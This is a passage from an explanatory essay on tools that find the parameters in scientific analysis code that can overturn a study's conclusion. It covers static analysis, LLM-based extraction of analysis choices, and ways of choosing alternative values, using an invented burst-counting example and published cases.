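# Sensitivity analysis tools for scientific code: finding the parameters that change a conclusion

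## What would such a tool do, and why is one wanted?

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and settings of a computation and rerunning it to see how much the result changes. Modellers in engineering, climate science and economics apply it to large simulations whose inputs they know only roughly. It applies just as well to the ordinary scripts that laboratories use to clean, filter and compare their data. Such a script can contain dozens of numbers and choices, such as the width of a smoothing filter, the cut-off above which a reading counts as an event, or the rule for dropping a participant. Many of these hardly matter, but a few may decide what the study reports, and the person who runs the script often does not know which. A sensitivity analysis tool for scientific code would automatically read the program, pick out the values that could reasonably have been different, rerun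 the program with other values, and warn the researcher about any that change the conclusion.

*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a case where a warning of this kind would have helped. A doctoral student in psychology asked ChatGPT to write a program that would process a signal the way a published paper had. The program had to make the signal's negative values positive, smooth the signal by averaging over a moving window, and merge events that fell close together so that one burst would not count twice. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines of code that ran, but the smoothing window was twice the intended length, and a later block commented "merge close bursts" merged nothing. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing odd until the interviewer asked about it.

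O'Brien, who works at the University of Michigan, had emailed 8,876 research employees of one large public university in May 2024, including graduate assistants. Of the 230 people who replied, 199 programmed for their research and had tried an AI tool for it. Nearly half were life scientists, and the median respondent had been programming for six years. Almost all had used ChatGPT in a browser, but only 57 had used an assistant built into their code editor. O'Brien then interviewed 14 of them, and ten supplied logs of their working sessions. The logs are the most valuable part of the study. Most interviewees were confident that they could catch bad code, but the logs contained three cases in which they did not catch it immediately or at all. The cases are too few, and the volunteers too narrow a group, to give an error rate. But O'Brien had not been looking for such failures, and judged that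 they were probably not rare.

Of the 14, eleven checked their code by running it and looking at the output, five read it line by line, and four relied on the AI model's explanation of the code it had written, a method O'Brien calls circular. Only two mentioned deliberately testing the code. Most of these checks could miss a doubled window, because the program runs without an error, the smoothed trace looks normal, and the line that sets the window is valid code. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare that line with the paper's methods section, or rerun the program with another window and see how the result changes.

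O'Brien suggests, in only a few sentences, that researchers could build tools to find the code blocks and parameters whose variation has serious consequences for the results. A table of research directions in the same paper calls this "smart highlighting of sensitive parameters". O'Brien thinks such a tool could draw on knowledge bases for particular fields and on numerical simulation, meaning repeated runs of the program with a parameter set to different values. The tool seems to need both. Field knowledge would keep it from testing absurd windows and raising alarms about them, while simulation would show whether the burst count depends on a window that field knowledge could only mark as unusual.

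The case for the tool has to allow for how much AI has changed since May 2024, though scientists' habits of checking code seem to have changed slowly. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, questioned 868 scientists in the summer of 2025. For each type of test they asked about, fewer than half of the scientists who knew it used it regularly. The number of generated lines a scientist accepted at once was the best single predictor of feeling productive with AI, but it explained only about a tenth of the variation. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, reviewed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI. Over half described running the code, and few mentioned automated tests or a second person's review.

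The bigger change is the spread of coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 20% of the quantitative social scientists it surveyed used them regularly in March 2026, and 40% in October. The company, which sells the agent Claude Code, also gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of free access. Of these, 39% used AI for robustness checks (reruns of an analysis with something changed), compared with 28% of a control group. So some researchers already use AI to do part of what O'Brien proposed, though the percentages don't show whether those checks varied the settings that mattered.

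Such a tool is still needed as models improve. A current agent would probably not write a merging block that merges nothing, but it still has to pick a window, and it can pick one without anybody noticing that there was a choice. Hammad and Nojiri (2026) similarly argue in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* that code that runs may still leave unclear which assumptions determine the final result. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day, and found substantial demand for ways to verify its output.

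### Parameters and conclusions

A parameter is any value or setting in a program that could reasonably have been different, whether a person typed it in, a software library supplied it as a default, or an AI assistant chose it. Some parameters are numbers. Others are methods or rules, called analysis choices here and forks in some papers.

Another of O'Brien's cases shows how easily an analysis choice can be mistaken for a coding detail. A staff member had inherited two blocks of code for checking whether online participants were paying attention, and asked ChatGPT which to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. But one block told participants to turn up their volume and try again, while the other allowed up to two more attempts and did not mention volume. The choice between them can affect who ends up in the data. Multiverse analysis is designed for such cases and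 runs every combination of these choices.

In symbols, a program with d parameters is a function

Y = f(x₁, x₂, ..., x_d),

where the x's are the parameters and Y is the output, the number on which the study's claim rests. The data stay fixed. If the program draws random numbers, the seed that starts the random sequence is one more x; otherwise Y would change between identical runs. One complete set of values for all the x's is a specification. The baseline is the program run with the values it currently has.

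The conclusion is the statement that the researcher draws from Y, such as "the treatment raises the rate". A tool cannot check that sentence directly, so someone has to turn it into a true-or-false test on Y. Here the obvious test is Y > 0. The conclusion still holds after a change of parameters if the test still comes out true.

The test has to be chosen carefully, because a tool with the wrong test will give the wrong warnings even if it does everything else well. For example, "the treatment raises the rate" and "the treatment raises the rate enough to matter to patients" are different tests on the same Y, and changing a parameter can make the second false while the first stays true.

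### Three different questions

Once a program has this form, a researcher can estimate how uncertain Y is by varying the parameters over their plausible values and looking at the spread of the results. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call this uncertainty analysis. They use the term sensitivity analysis for finding which parameters are responsible for the spread. Such an analysis might show that one parameter accounts for 70% of the variation. Methods range from changing one parameter while holding the rest fixed (one-at-a-time analysis) to computing Sobol indices, which give each parameter a share of the output's variance.

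Neither answer shows whether the conclusion survives. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that tests whether the conclusions of published cancer studies stay stable under reasonable alternative choices. A reasonable alternative is another value or method that a competent researcher could justify for the same question. This restriction matters because almost any conclusion will fail if the alternatives can be silly or can change the question being studied.

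Saltelli and colleagues report that modellers tend to treat uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis as the same thing, and that economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean checking whether a result is robust. They think the economists' usage may come from an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer.

The confusion matters in practice because many tools rank parameters by their influence on the output. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) lists such rankings among the standard products of sensitivity analysis. A ranking helps researchers decide which parameters to measure better and which to fix, but it doesn't show where the conclusion stops holding. Suppose Y is 1 at the baseline, and one parameter can raise it to 50 while another can lower it to −1. The first parameter would rank higher, but only the second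 threatens a claim that Y is above zero.

### Bugs and defensible values

A bug has a right answer, so the remedy is to fix it, with no alternatives to explore. The block that should have merged close bursts but merged none is a bug, because its own comment states its purpose and no competent researcher would defend the result. In O'Brien's third case, also a bug, ChatGPT was asked to add a feature to a program that controlled cameras and dropped the lines that turned the cameras on. The researcher found out the next day, when there was no data from the night.

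The doubled window is harder to classify. It is wrong by the standard of the paper the student meant to follow, but it might be an acceptable way to smooth that signal, and O'Brien adds that it need not have led the student to a very different reading of the data. Whether the code matches what the researcher intended is therefore a separate question from whether the difference matters.

Current advice to scientists deals mainly with bugs. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing tests before asking an AI for code, then reading the code it returns critically. This is sound advice for bugs, but a test compares the program's behaviour with an expected result, and many parameters have no single expected value.

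Burst detection, the student's own task, is a good example. A neural burst is a brief episode of strong rhythmic activity in a brain recording. Power, Aydin and colleagues (2026) report in *A neuroscientist’s guide to neural burst detection* that the field has no standard procedure for finding one. Some researchers count a burst when the signal's amplitude rises above its 75th percentile, others when it passes the 90th, and others when it exceeds a multiple of the median. Some also require a minimum duration, such as 100 milliseconds. Power and colleagues ran five detection methods on the same ten minutes of recording from one person. The methods found different, partly overlapping sets of bursts, and the simpler ones generally found more. They warn that a method's settings can substantially influence results. They advise fitting thresholds and window lengths to the dataset and the research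 aim, but two careful people following that advice could still choose different settings.

The two kinds of problem overlap, because varying parameters can also expose coding errors. Saltelli and colleagues remark that it is unusual to vary all of a model's parameters together without finding errors in the model, since it is more likely to crash or misbehave as more of them change. They also note that when an output depends strongly on a supposedly irrelevant input, the cause may be a coding mistake or a real feature of the system that nobody expected. An input with no effect can also be a clue, and this one would have helped the psychology student. Changing the merge gap in that program would presumably have left the burst count unchanged, which is a good reason to read the merging code.

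### An invented example: counting bursts

In this made-up example, a script reads brain recordings from a group of patients and a group of healthy volunteers, counts the bursts, and reports Y, the patients' average number of bursts per minute minus the volunteers'. The conclusion is that patients have more bursts per minute, so the test is Y > 0.

Three parameters could reasonably have been different. For each, 0 stands for the current value and 1 for a defensible alternative:

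- W, the smoothing window: 100 milliseconds now, 50 as the alternative.
- T, the detection threshold: the 75th percentile of the signal's amplitude now, the 90th as the alternative.
- G, the merge gap, below which two bursts count as one: 20 milliseconds now, 50 as the alternative.

Suppose that the script's output follows the formula

Y = 2 + 6W − 1.5T − 1.5G.

A real script has no such formula, so a tool would have to find the same facts by running it. Two values for each of three parameters give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications, few enough to run them all.

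| W (window) | T (threshold) | G (merge gap) | Y | Is Y above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (baseline) | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | **no** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |

The output Y ranges from −1 to 8 around a baseline of 2. The window causes most of this spread, since switching W moves Y by 6 and switching either of the other two parameters moves it by only 1.5. But switching the window doesn't threaten the conclusion, because setting W to 1 moves Y far enough above zero that the conclusion holds for any values of the other two parameters.

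Changing the two weaker parameters together changes the conclusion. Y is 2 at baseline, and raising the threshold or widening the merge gap lowers it by 1.5, so either change alone leaves Y at 0.5 and both together take it to −1. A researcher who altered one setting at a time would see 8, 0.5 and 0.5, and might reasonably report that the result was robust. This happens even though T and G do not interact in the formula, because their effects add up. How worried the researcher should be depends on how plausible the pair is. If most laboratories in the field used the 90th percentile and a 50-millisecond gap, the one row in eight where the conclusion fails would be the row closest to normal practice.

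Real burst studies sometimes run a grid like this. In *A reproducible event-driven analytical framework for ECG-derived skin sympathetic nerve activity analysis*, Rahmani, Hertel and colleagues (2026) recorded bursts of nerve activity in 50 anaesthetised pigs while briefly obstructing their breathing. They found that the signal spent more time above the burst threshold during the obstruction than before it. They then repeated the comparison over a grid of two settings that help determine the threshold, a percentile and a multiple of the signal's normal variability. The median difference was positive at every combination, so the conclusion held across the grid. The grid did not include the one-second smoothing window, so the conclusion could still depend on that setting.

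## How can a tool find the parameters in a piece of code?

A tool can search for parameters by static analysis, which examines the program's text without running it, or it can ask a language model to list the decisions in the code. Static analysis is fast, repeatable, and good at finding values. Language models are less reliable, but they can also find choices that don't appear as values.

The code below is an invented fragment of the burst-counting script. The signals have 1,000 readings per second, so a window of 100 readings lasts 100 milliseconds.

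```python
cfg = json.load(open("config.json"))

def burst_rate(signal, window=100, gap=20):
    smooth = uniform_filter1d(np.abs(signal), window)
    cutoff = np.percentile(smooth, cfg["percentile"])
    bursts = merge_close(smooth > cutoff, gap)
    return len(bursts) / 10      # ten-minute recordings

people = people[people.noise < 0.3].dropna()
people["rate"] = people.signal.apply(burst_rate)
patients = people[people.group == "patient"]
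others = people[people.group == "volunteer"].sample(30, random_state=7)
Y = patients.rate.mean() - others.rate.mean()

plt.hist(people.rate, bins=40)
```

The file `config.json` sets the detection threshold at the 75th percentile. The function `merge_close`, in a third file, merges bursts and also discards any shorter than 100 milliseconds.

### Collecting the values

The tool starts by parsing the program into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node is one grammatical unit and the nodes below it are its parts. For example, the last line of `burst_rate` becomes a return node with a division below it, and below the division are a call to `len` and the constant 10. Python comes with a module that builds such trees. The tool can then walk the tree and collect every constant along with its role, whereas a search for digits would find only the numbers. Here it would find seven numbers and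 record that 100 is the default value of the argument `window` and that 7 is a random seed.

Real scripts are messier, so some analysers tidy them first. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026), which looks for hidden faults in machine-learning scripts, copies the body of each self-defined function into the main script, replaces abbreviations such as `pd` with the library's full name, splits lines that do several things, and writes out each pass of a loop over a fixed list. In the fragment, the noise limit and the `dropna` call exclude people for different reasons, and splitting would put them on separate lines. A tool should also record loops over a list, because if a script already tries several values of something, its author was probably unsure about it.

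The threshold of 75 is in `config.json`, not in the Python file. To find it, the tool has to detect that the script reads `config.json`, open that file, and match the "percentile" entry to the line that uses it.

### Defaults that never appear in the text

A function call usually omits most of the arguments it could take, and the library fills them in with defaults that don't appear in the script. By default, the smoothing function in the fragment mirrors the signal at both ends of a recording, and the percentile function interpolates between neighbouring readings. `dropna` by default removes a person if any column is empty, even one the analysis never uses, which could shrink the sample a good deal.

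Static analysis can find many of the parameters that code leaves at their defaults by comparing each call with the function's signature, which lists the arguments and their default values. However, the listed default is not always the value used. *Mining Documentation to Extract Hyperparameter Schemas* (2020) describes how the machine-learning library scikit-learn sometimes gave "warn" as a default to alert users that the real default was about to change. The paper's solution was to create the object with no arguments, fit it to data, and then read off the values it had used.

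A hidden default can change a result substantially, as happened in air-pollution research. Around 2000, many researchers estimated the effect of airborne particles on daily deaths with `gam`, a function in the statistics package S-Plus. It separates the effect of pollution from those of season and weather by repeated approximation, and stops when a round changes the answer by less than a set tolerance. The default tolerance was 0.001, with at most 10 rounds. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, reran their own analysis of the 90 largest US cities with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 rounds. The estimated rise in deaths for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to 0.27%.

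To check which settings were more accurate, they simulated 1,000 series of daily deaths with the effect of pollution set to 0.51%. `gam` overestimated the effect by 36% on average with the default settings and by 7% with the strict ones. The effect of pollution on any one day's deaths is so small that a tolerance of 0.001 let the function stop too early.

The same group discussed the consequences in an editorial, *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002). The conclusion that pollution raises mortality held under both settings, with a probability of essentially 1. But the US Environmental Protection Agency was using such estimates to calculate how many deaths pollution causes, and that number fell. Researchers who had used `gam` had to repeat their analyses.

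A tool that collected only the numbers in the team's script would have missed the tolerance, which they left at its default. It would have found only the setting they chose by hand, which controlled how closely the model followed the seasons. The tolerance seems to have mattered at least as much. It moved the estimate by 0.14 percentage points, while a much looser seasonal fit moved the estimate by 0.10 in a related model without `gam`. The tolerance is closer to a bug than to an analysis choice, since nobody would defend stopping the computation too early. The makers of S-Plus changed the default in a later version, so a tool should read defaults from the installed version of a library, not its current manual.

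Other defaults are just one of several sensible options. Seurat and Scanpy are two common packages for analysing gene activity in single cells. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* reports considerable differences when both run the standard analysis on the same data with default settings. *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* describes one difference in how they pick marker genes, which distinguish one group of cells from the others. By default, Scanpy picks only genes that are more active in the group, while Seurat can also pick genes that are less active. Few analysts are likely to notice that they have chosen between these options.

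### Tracing back from the result

By now the list contains many values that can't affect the conclusion. To remove them, the tool starts at the line that computes Y and works backwards, keeping every value that line depends on, directly or through other lines. Y depends on the two groups' rates, the rates depend on `burst_rate`, and `burst_rate` depends on the window, the gap and the threshold. The histogram also uses the rates, but Y doesn't use the histogram, so the tool removes the bin count, 40, from the list.

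A tool that traces code forwards from the data, rather than backwards from the result, can pick up operations that don't affect the result. *Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction from Published Software Packages* (2023) describes a tracer that starts from a data file and lists every operation on it. For one brain-imaging script, the list included two statistical tests, but also `head`, which scientists mostly use to look at the first few rows. The tool must also follow conditions. If a script switches to another test when a group has fewer than 20 members, the 20 affects the result even though it isn't part of the calculation.

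For the fragment, these steps give the following list. It leaves out many other defaults, most of them irrelevant.

| Value | Where it sits | Can it reach Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold, 75th percentile | configuration file | yes |
| Smoothing window, 100 | default argument | yes |
| Merge gap, 20 | default argument | yes |
| Minimum burst length, 100 ms | another file | yes |
| Noise limit, 0.3 | script | yes |
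| Number of volunteers sampled, 30 | script | yes |
| Random seed, 7 | script | yes |
| Recording length, 10 minutes | script | yes, but it is a fact |
| Histogram bins, 40 | script | no |
| Mirroring at the ends of a recording | library default | yes |
| Interpolation in the percentile | library default | yes |
| Dropping a person if any column is empty | library default | yes |

Tracing cannot distinguish facts about the data from analysis choices, because the syntax tree does not mark the difference. For example, the recording length reaches Y, but nobody could defend another value because the recordings lasted ten minutes.

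The minimum burst length is the easiest value to miss, because the tool has to follow a call into another file to find it. In *Beyond Local Patterns*, Mahmoudi, Moha and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of tracing adds. Their analyser searches machine-learning programs for 22 "code smells", patterns that run without error but make the results harder to trust or reproduce. The list, from *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022), includes models trained without explicit settings and randomness without a fixed seed. Six people first read the relevant code of ten projects and agreed on 2,547 cases of these smells.

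The analyser found 69% of them using the syntax tree alone, and 88% when it also followed execution order, data and links between files. About nine in ten of its reports were correct either way. Almost all of the gain came from cases where the evidence was spread out. For evidence in several functions of one file, the number found rose from 205 to 594 out of 607, and for evidence in several files, it rose from 17 to 81 out of 94. The analysis took under four seconds for the median project in a larger collection of 890.

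Static analysis could not find most of the remaining cases. The analyser found 44 of the 132 that depended on configuration files, command-line arguments or similar settings, and none of the 110 that appeared only at run time. Mahmoudi and colleagues note that running the code could recover some of these, but that it takes a working environment and suitable data, both of which a sensitivity analysis tool needs anyway. The tool could record the arguments that each function receives during the baseline run, which would also show many of the hidden defaults.

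### Choices that are not values

Several decisions in the fragment are missing from the table, and they may matter more than any it lists. For example, the script computes the cut-off inside `burst_rate`, separately for each person. Every person's smoothed signal is therefore above the cut-off for a quarter of the time, and the groups can differ only in how that time breaks up into bursts. With one cut-off for everybody, people with stronger signals would spend more time above it. This decision is set only by the position of the line that computes the cut-off, so it does not appear as a constant.

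The order of steps is another such choice. The script makes the signal positive and then smooths it, whereas smoothing first would cancel out much of a fast oscillation. Other choices are a function's name, such as `mean` where `median` would also do, or a whole step, such as the noise filter. Steps that the script leaves out are the hardest to find. If the patients are older than the volunteers, a researcher might well adjust for age, but if the script doesn't, the tree has no node for that adjustment.

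To pick out the changes that matter, a tool has to know what each step in the code is for, because most ways of deleting, replacing or moving a step would break the program or make it answer a different question. Language models can often work out a step's purpose from the code.

### Extraction by language model: AssumptionMiner

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, describes a system that lists the decisions an AI model made when it wrote a program. An implicit assumption, by Wu's definition, is a statement that

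1. the user's request does not contain,
2. the code behaves as if it were true, and
3. has at least one alternative that would also satisfy the request but would make the code behave differently on some input.

For example, a model asked to find two numbers in a list with a given sum returned their positions instead of the numbers, and returned an empty list if no pair existed. The request hadn't specified either behavior.

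Wu's definition of an implicit assumption is close to the meaning of "parameter" here, with two differences. First, it depends on the request. If a psychologist asks for a 100-millisecond window, the window is no longer an implicit assumption, though another window might still overturn the conclusion. A sensitivity analysis tool would therefore do better to give the model only the research question and the code. Second, the definition requires only that the alternative satisfy the request, not that a competent researcher could defend it.

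The extraction prompt includes the request and the code, and asks the model to act as an expert software engineer auditing the code for implicit design decisions. The model first lists every decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. It then puts the decisions into a fixed format, with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity. On 30 test tasks, this two-step prompt had an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.41 for simply asking the model to list its assumptions. F1 combines the share of extracted assumptions that were right with the share of all assumptions found, and a perfect score is 1.

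To vary an assumption, a tool must also find the lines that implement it. AssumptionMiner takes keywords from the assumption's description and its alternatives, searches for them in the types of syntax-tree node that suit the assumption's category, and keeps the smallest matching piece of code. On 109 assumptions that two developers had checked, this found roughly the right lines 57% of the time, slightly less often than a plain keyword search (61%). The best version, which used a language model for the matching, reached 64%. When the system rewrote only the linked lines to change an assumption, 17% of the programs no longer compiled, mostly because other code still relied on the old choice.

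The full benchmark has 180 tasks and 676 assumptions, or nearly four for each program of about 11 lines. The best combination of open models reached an F1 of 0.816 when an answer only had to name the correct category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when it also had to name the same decision as the reference. The lower score is the relevant one for sensitivity analysis, because a tool has to know the specific decision before it can change it and rerun the program.

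Even 0.66 is hard to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and people checked only the 30 tasks written for the benchmark, so a model that found a real assumption GPT-4o had overlooked would be marked wrong. The models Wu tested were also far from the best available in 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are general programming exercises, not scientific analyses. The six categories are input checks, output format, error handling, storage, speed and security. None covers which participants to exclude or which statistical test to run, and some of the speed decisions, such as how to search a list, would not change a scientific result. It is therefore still unclear how well the method finds the choices in a real analysis script.

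### Extraction from many scripts: ForkSCOPE

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses 223 real analysis scripts, all written to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Human research teams wrote 19 of them, and AI agents wrote the other 204 for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026).

ForkSCOPE first has a language model divide each script into lines that contain a decision and lines that don't, such as those that load files or draw plots. The program rejects any answer that leaves a line unassigned. This is useful because a model that only lists decisions can skip part of a script without anyone noticing. But the lines without decisions include a "configuration" type, and a sensitivity analysis would need to recheck those lines because they often set thresholds.

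The next step merges descriptions of the same option. The model had described 3,946 decisions, nearly all in different words. Two descriptions count as the same option if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did, and unclear cases stay separate. Merging left 777 options.

It then groups the options that compete with each other, by asking whether one competent analyst could use both in one script. Excluding noisy recordings and dropping people with missing data are separate analysis choices, because an analyst can do both. A separate cut-off for each person and a common cut-off are rival options within one choice, because the same main analysis can't use both. Reruns labelled as robustness checks don't count as using both. The program also splits up supposed rivals if they occur together in two or more analyses. This produced 317 choices.

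Most of these hardly matter, because few analyses faced them or nearly all settled them the same way. To find the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues calculate an effective number of options,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...),

where each p is the share of analyses that took an option, and never facing the choice counts as an option too. A 90–10 split gives N = 1.22, and a 60–40 split gives 1.92. They call a choice pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses faced it and N is above 1.5. Seventeen choices qualified.

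A statistical model that knew only how each AI analysis had made these 17 choices predicted 26% of the variation in the verdict, which was whether the analysis found the hypothesis supported, but only 3% of the variation in effect size. In a slightly wider set of 36 choices, the method for estimating standard errors contributed most to the verdict. This makes sense, because standard errors largely decide whether a result counts as statistically significant. However, the choices were not randomly assigned, and some of the agents had instructions to look for support, which could have influenced both their methods and their verdicts. So the method can show which choices analysts disagree about, but the tool still has to rerun the program to measure the effect of each one.

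### Silent decisions

ForkSCOPE also compares each script with its written report. Between 7 and 9% of the decisions were silent, meaning they appeared in the code but not in the report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading, and nobody has yet established which reading is more accurate.

Working from the reports alone recovered fewer decisions than those figures might suggest, about 64% of those in the AI agents' analyses and 53% of those in the human teams'. Presumably many reports mention decisions too vaguely to reconstruct. A tool that relied on a paper's methods section would therefore miss many decisions, and these are the ones reviewers had no chance to question. The doubled window in O'Brien's study could easily have been one of them, because the student didn't know about it.

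### Why a fixed list of decision types falls short

It would be simpler to give the model a list of typical decisions to fill in, but the list would miss decisions that its author didn't expect. Bertran and colleagues used this approach, with a separate list for each dataset. Balaji and colleagues found that a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from the football analyses fitted none of the entries in a 21-entry list, and at least one of these decisions had shifted a conclusion. Of the choices that ForkSCOPE found most often, 60% had no counterpart in the list. A researcher is also likely to have already thought about the decisions that a list does include.

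An open search doesn't give the same answer every time. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of choices ranged from about 281 to 317. Nearly all of the variation was in choices that few analyses had faced, and two complete runs of the system agreed on all 40 choices that more than ten analyses had faced. They also checked the groups by hand and found that some combined two decisions, such as which variables enter a model and how to transform them. If a tool varied both decisions together, its user could not tell which one had changed the result.

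A tool that checks a single script has no collection of other analyses to compare it with, but the line-by-line division still works and cost about $2 for each analysis. Models can invent decisions. One model in Wu's tests reported that login tokens expired after an hour, though the code set no expiry. The tool can guard against this by requiring the model to name the lines for each decision, then checking that those lines lie on the path back from Y. There is no comparable check for decisions that the model overlooks, and these do more harm because the tool can never flag them, whereas an invented decision wastes only a few reruns. Pooling the answers of several models is therefore probably worthwhile. In Wu's tests, scored by category, the better of two open models found 75% of the assumptions alone, and the two together found 86%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 80% to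 76%.

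## Which alternative values should be tried?

The alternative values a tool tries for each parameter largely decide what the check finds. If the range is too narrow, a parameter that could overturn the conclusion will look harmless, and if it includes absurd values, almost any parameter will seem able to overturn the conclusion.

In the burst-counting example, the conclusion fails when the threshold rises from the 75th to the 90th percentile and the merge gap widens from 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the effects grow in proportion to the change, a tool that went no further than the 80th percentile and 25 milliseconds would still get a Y of 1.25 and miss the failure. But a merge gap of five seconds would join nearly every burst to its neighbours in patients and volunteers alike, so both groups' rates, and the difference between them, would fall close to zero. The tool might then flag the merge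 gap because of a value that nobody would use.

The number of alternatives also affects the share of specifications in which the conclusion fails. With all three parameters free, it fails in 1 of 8. If a protocol fixes the window at 100 milliseconds, it fails in 1 of 4. The share doubles because the protocol excludes the four specifications with the shorter window, all of which supported the conclusion. Keeping both windows and adding a third that also raised Y would instead cut the share to 1 in 12.

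The same specification fails each time, so a tool should show it to the researcher and not just report a percentage. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn that readers may assume the most frequent results in a multiverse analysis are the most likely, although the specifications may not be equally plausible. Weighting the specifications by probability can account for this, but the weights also need to be justified.

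### Where ranges come from

When a parameter is a measurement, its measurement error gives a range of values to try. For example, an economic model of a new drug might include the chance of relapse, estimated from a trial. PBAC's *3A.9 Uncertainty analysis*, guidance from the committee that advises the Australian government on which medicines to subsidise, asks applicants to set ranges from intervals such as the 95% confidence interval. It also suggests a type of distribution for each kind of input, such as a beta distribution for probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

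Ranges taken from confidence intervals have the firmest basis, but they cover only the error in the estimate, not the possibility that a trial's patients were unusual. Most settings in a script have no such range. A smoothing window, for example, has no confidence interval because it isn't an estimate.

Published values are an obvious source of alternatives, but the range then depends on which papers the analyst picks. *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis* (Paleari and Confalonieri, 2016) tested how much this matters for a crop model called WARM by repeating the analysis with different parameter distributions, to imitate analysts who had relied on different papers. The two most influential parameters swapped places in 22% of cases. Most of the instability came from parameters that had non-linear effects or interacted with others.

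When the evidence fits several distributions, an analyst can wait for more information or use the competing distributions to get a preliminary picture (Borgonovo et al., 2021). A tool could easily run the analysis with each distribution and report whether the parameter ranking changes.

Software manuals are useful for units, permitted values and links between settings, but a program usually accepts a far wider range of values than anyone could defend. A percentile function, for instance, accepts anything from 0 to 100. The default is a kind of recommendation, but it can be a bad one, as with the S-Plus tolerance.

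Experts can supply parameter ranges directly, but they may find it easier to say what the output should look like. A neurologist might have no opinion about percentiles but know roughly how many bursts per minute to expect in a healthy person. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes a check that uses this kind of knowledge. The analyst picks an easily interpreted summary of the output, decides which values would be plausible, and runs simulations to see whether the summary stays within them. The analyst can also work in reverse, adjusting the parameters' distributions until the simulated summaries match what the expert expects.

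The burst-counting tool could use such a check to discard any threshold that gave healthy volunteers an implausible number of bursts. But the summary must not be Y itself, because an expert who ruled out settings where patients came out lower than volunteers would remove the cases the tool is meant to find.

When none of these sources is available, a common fallback is to vary every parameter by 10% in each direction, which is easy to automate but ignores how uncertain each parameter is. The merge gap would run only from 18 to 22 milliseconds and the threshold from the 67.5th to the 82.5th percentile, so the tool would never try the pair that overturns the conclusion. For a threshold at the 95th percentile, adding 10% gives 104.5, which is not a valid percentile. In the air-pollution case, the researchers made the tolerance a trillion times stricter, and a 10% change would presumably have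 shown nothing. A failure after a sensible 10% change is worth knowing about, but passing this test is little evidence that a conclusion is robust.

### Retrieving values from papers and manuals

Language models can do much of the work of collecting published values. *SIMAGENTS* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a cosmology paper and writes the settings files needed to run its simulation. Cosmologists usually need hours or days to do this by hand, because they have to find the values in the paper, convert the units and follow a manual that can run to dozens of pages.

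SimAgents splits the work between two AI agents. A physics agent is given only the paper and extracts values such as the size of the simulated region and the density of matter. A software agent, given only the manual, checks that the list is complete and valid, then writes the file in the required format. The physics agent reviews the file, and the two exchange corrections. Two rounds of discussion worked best.

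Zhang and colleagues tested the system, running on GPT-4, on 41 published simulations whose settings people had extracted by hand. Of the settings it returned, 97.8% were correct, and it found 99.6% of those it should have found. Its F1 score was 98.7%, compared with 93.6% for a single agent given both documents. Each paper took about two minutes and cost about 25 cents. With a much smaller model the F1 score fell to 81%, so model quality matters, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4.

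SimAgents still makes errors that are a problem for sensitivity analysis. It averaged 0.46 value errors per simulation, which are settings with a plausible but wrong number or unit. In one illustration, a box 100 megaparsecs wide becomes 100 kiloparsecs wide, a thousand times too small, and the simulated universe looks completely different. A tool that mistook the wrong width for a published alternative would raise a false alarm. SimAgents also invented about 0.3 settings per simulation, but Zhang and colleagues consider these easier to spot.

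SimAgents recovers the settings of one study at a time, but a range needs values from many studies. Comparing those values could make errors easier to catch. If 20 papers used simulation boxes between 50 and 500 megaparsecs and one seemed to use 0.1, the tool could recheck that paper. However, a search of published papers will miss values that the papers left out and good options that few people have used.

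### Parameters that have to move together

Values that are sensible on their own may not be sensible together, sometimes because arithmetic links the parameters. In a model of a flat universe, for example, the shares of matter and dark energy have to add up to one (ignoring radiation), so a tool should vary one and calculate the other. The burst-counting script has a similar link because its window and merge gap are both numbers of readings. If the tool halved the number of readings per second, it would have to halve both settings to keep them at 100 and 20 milliseconds.

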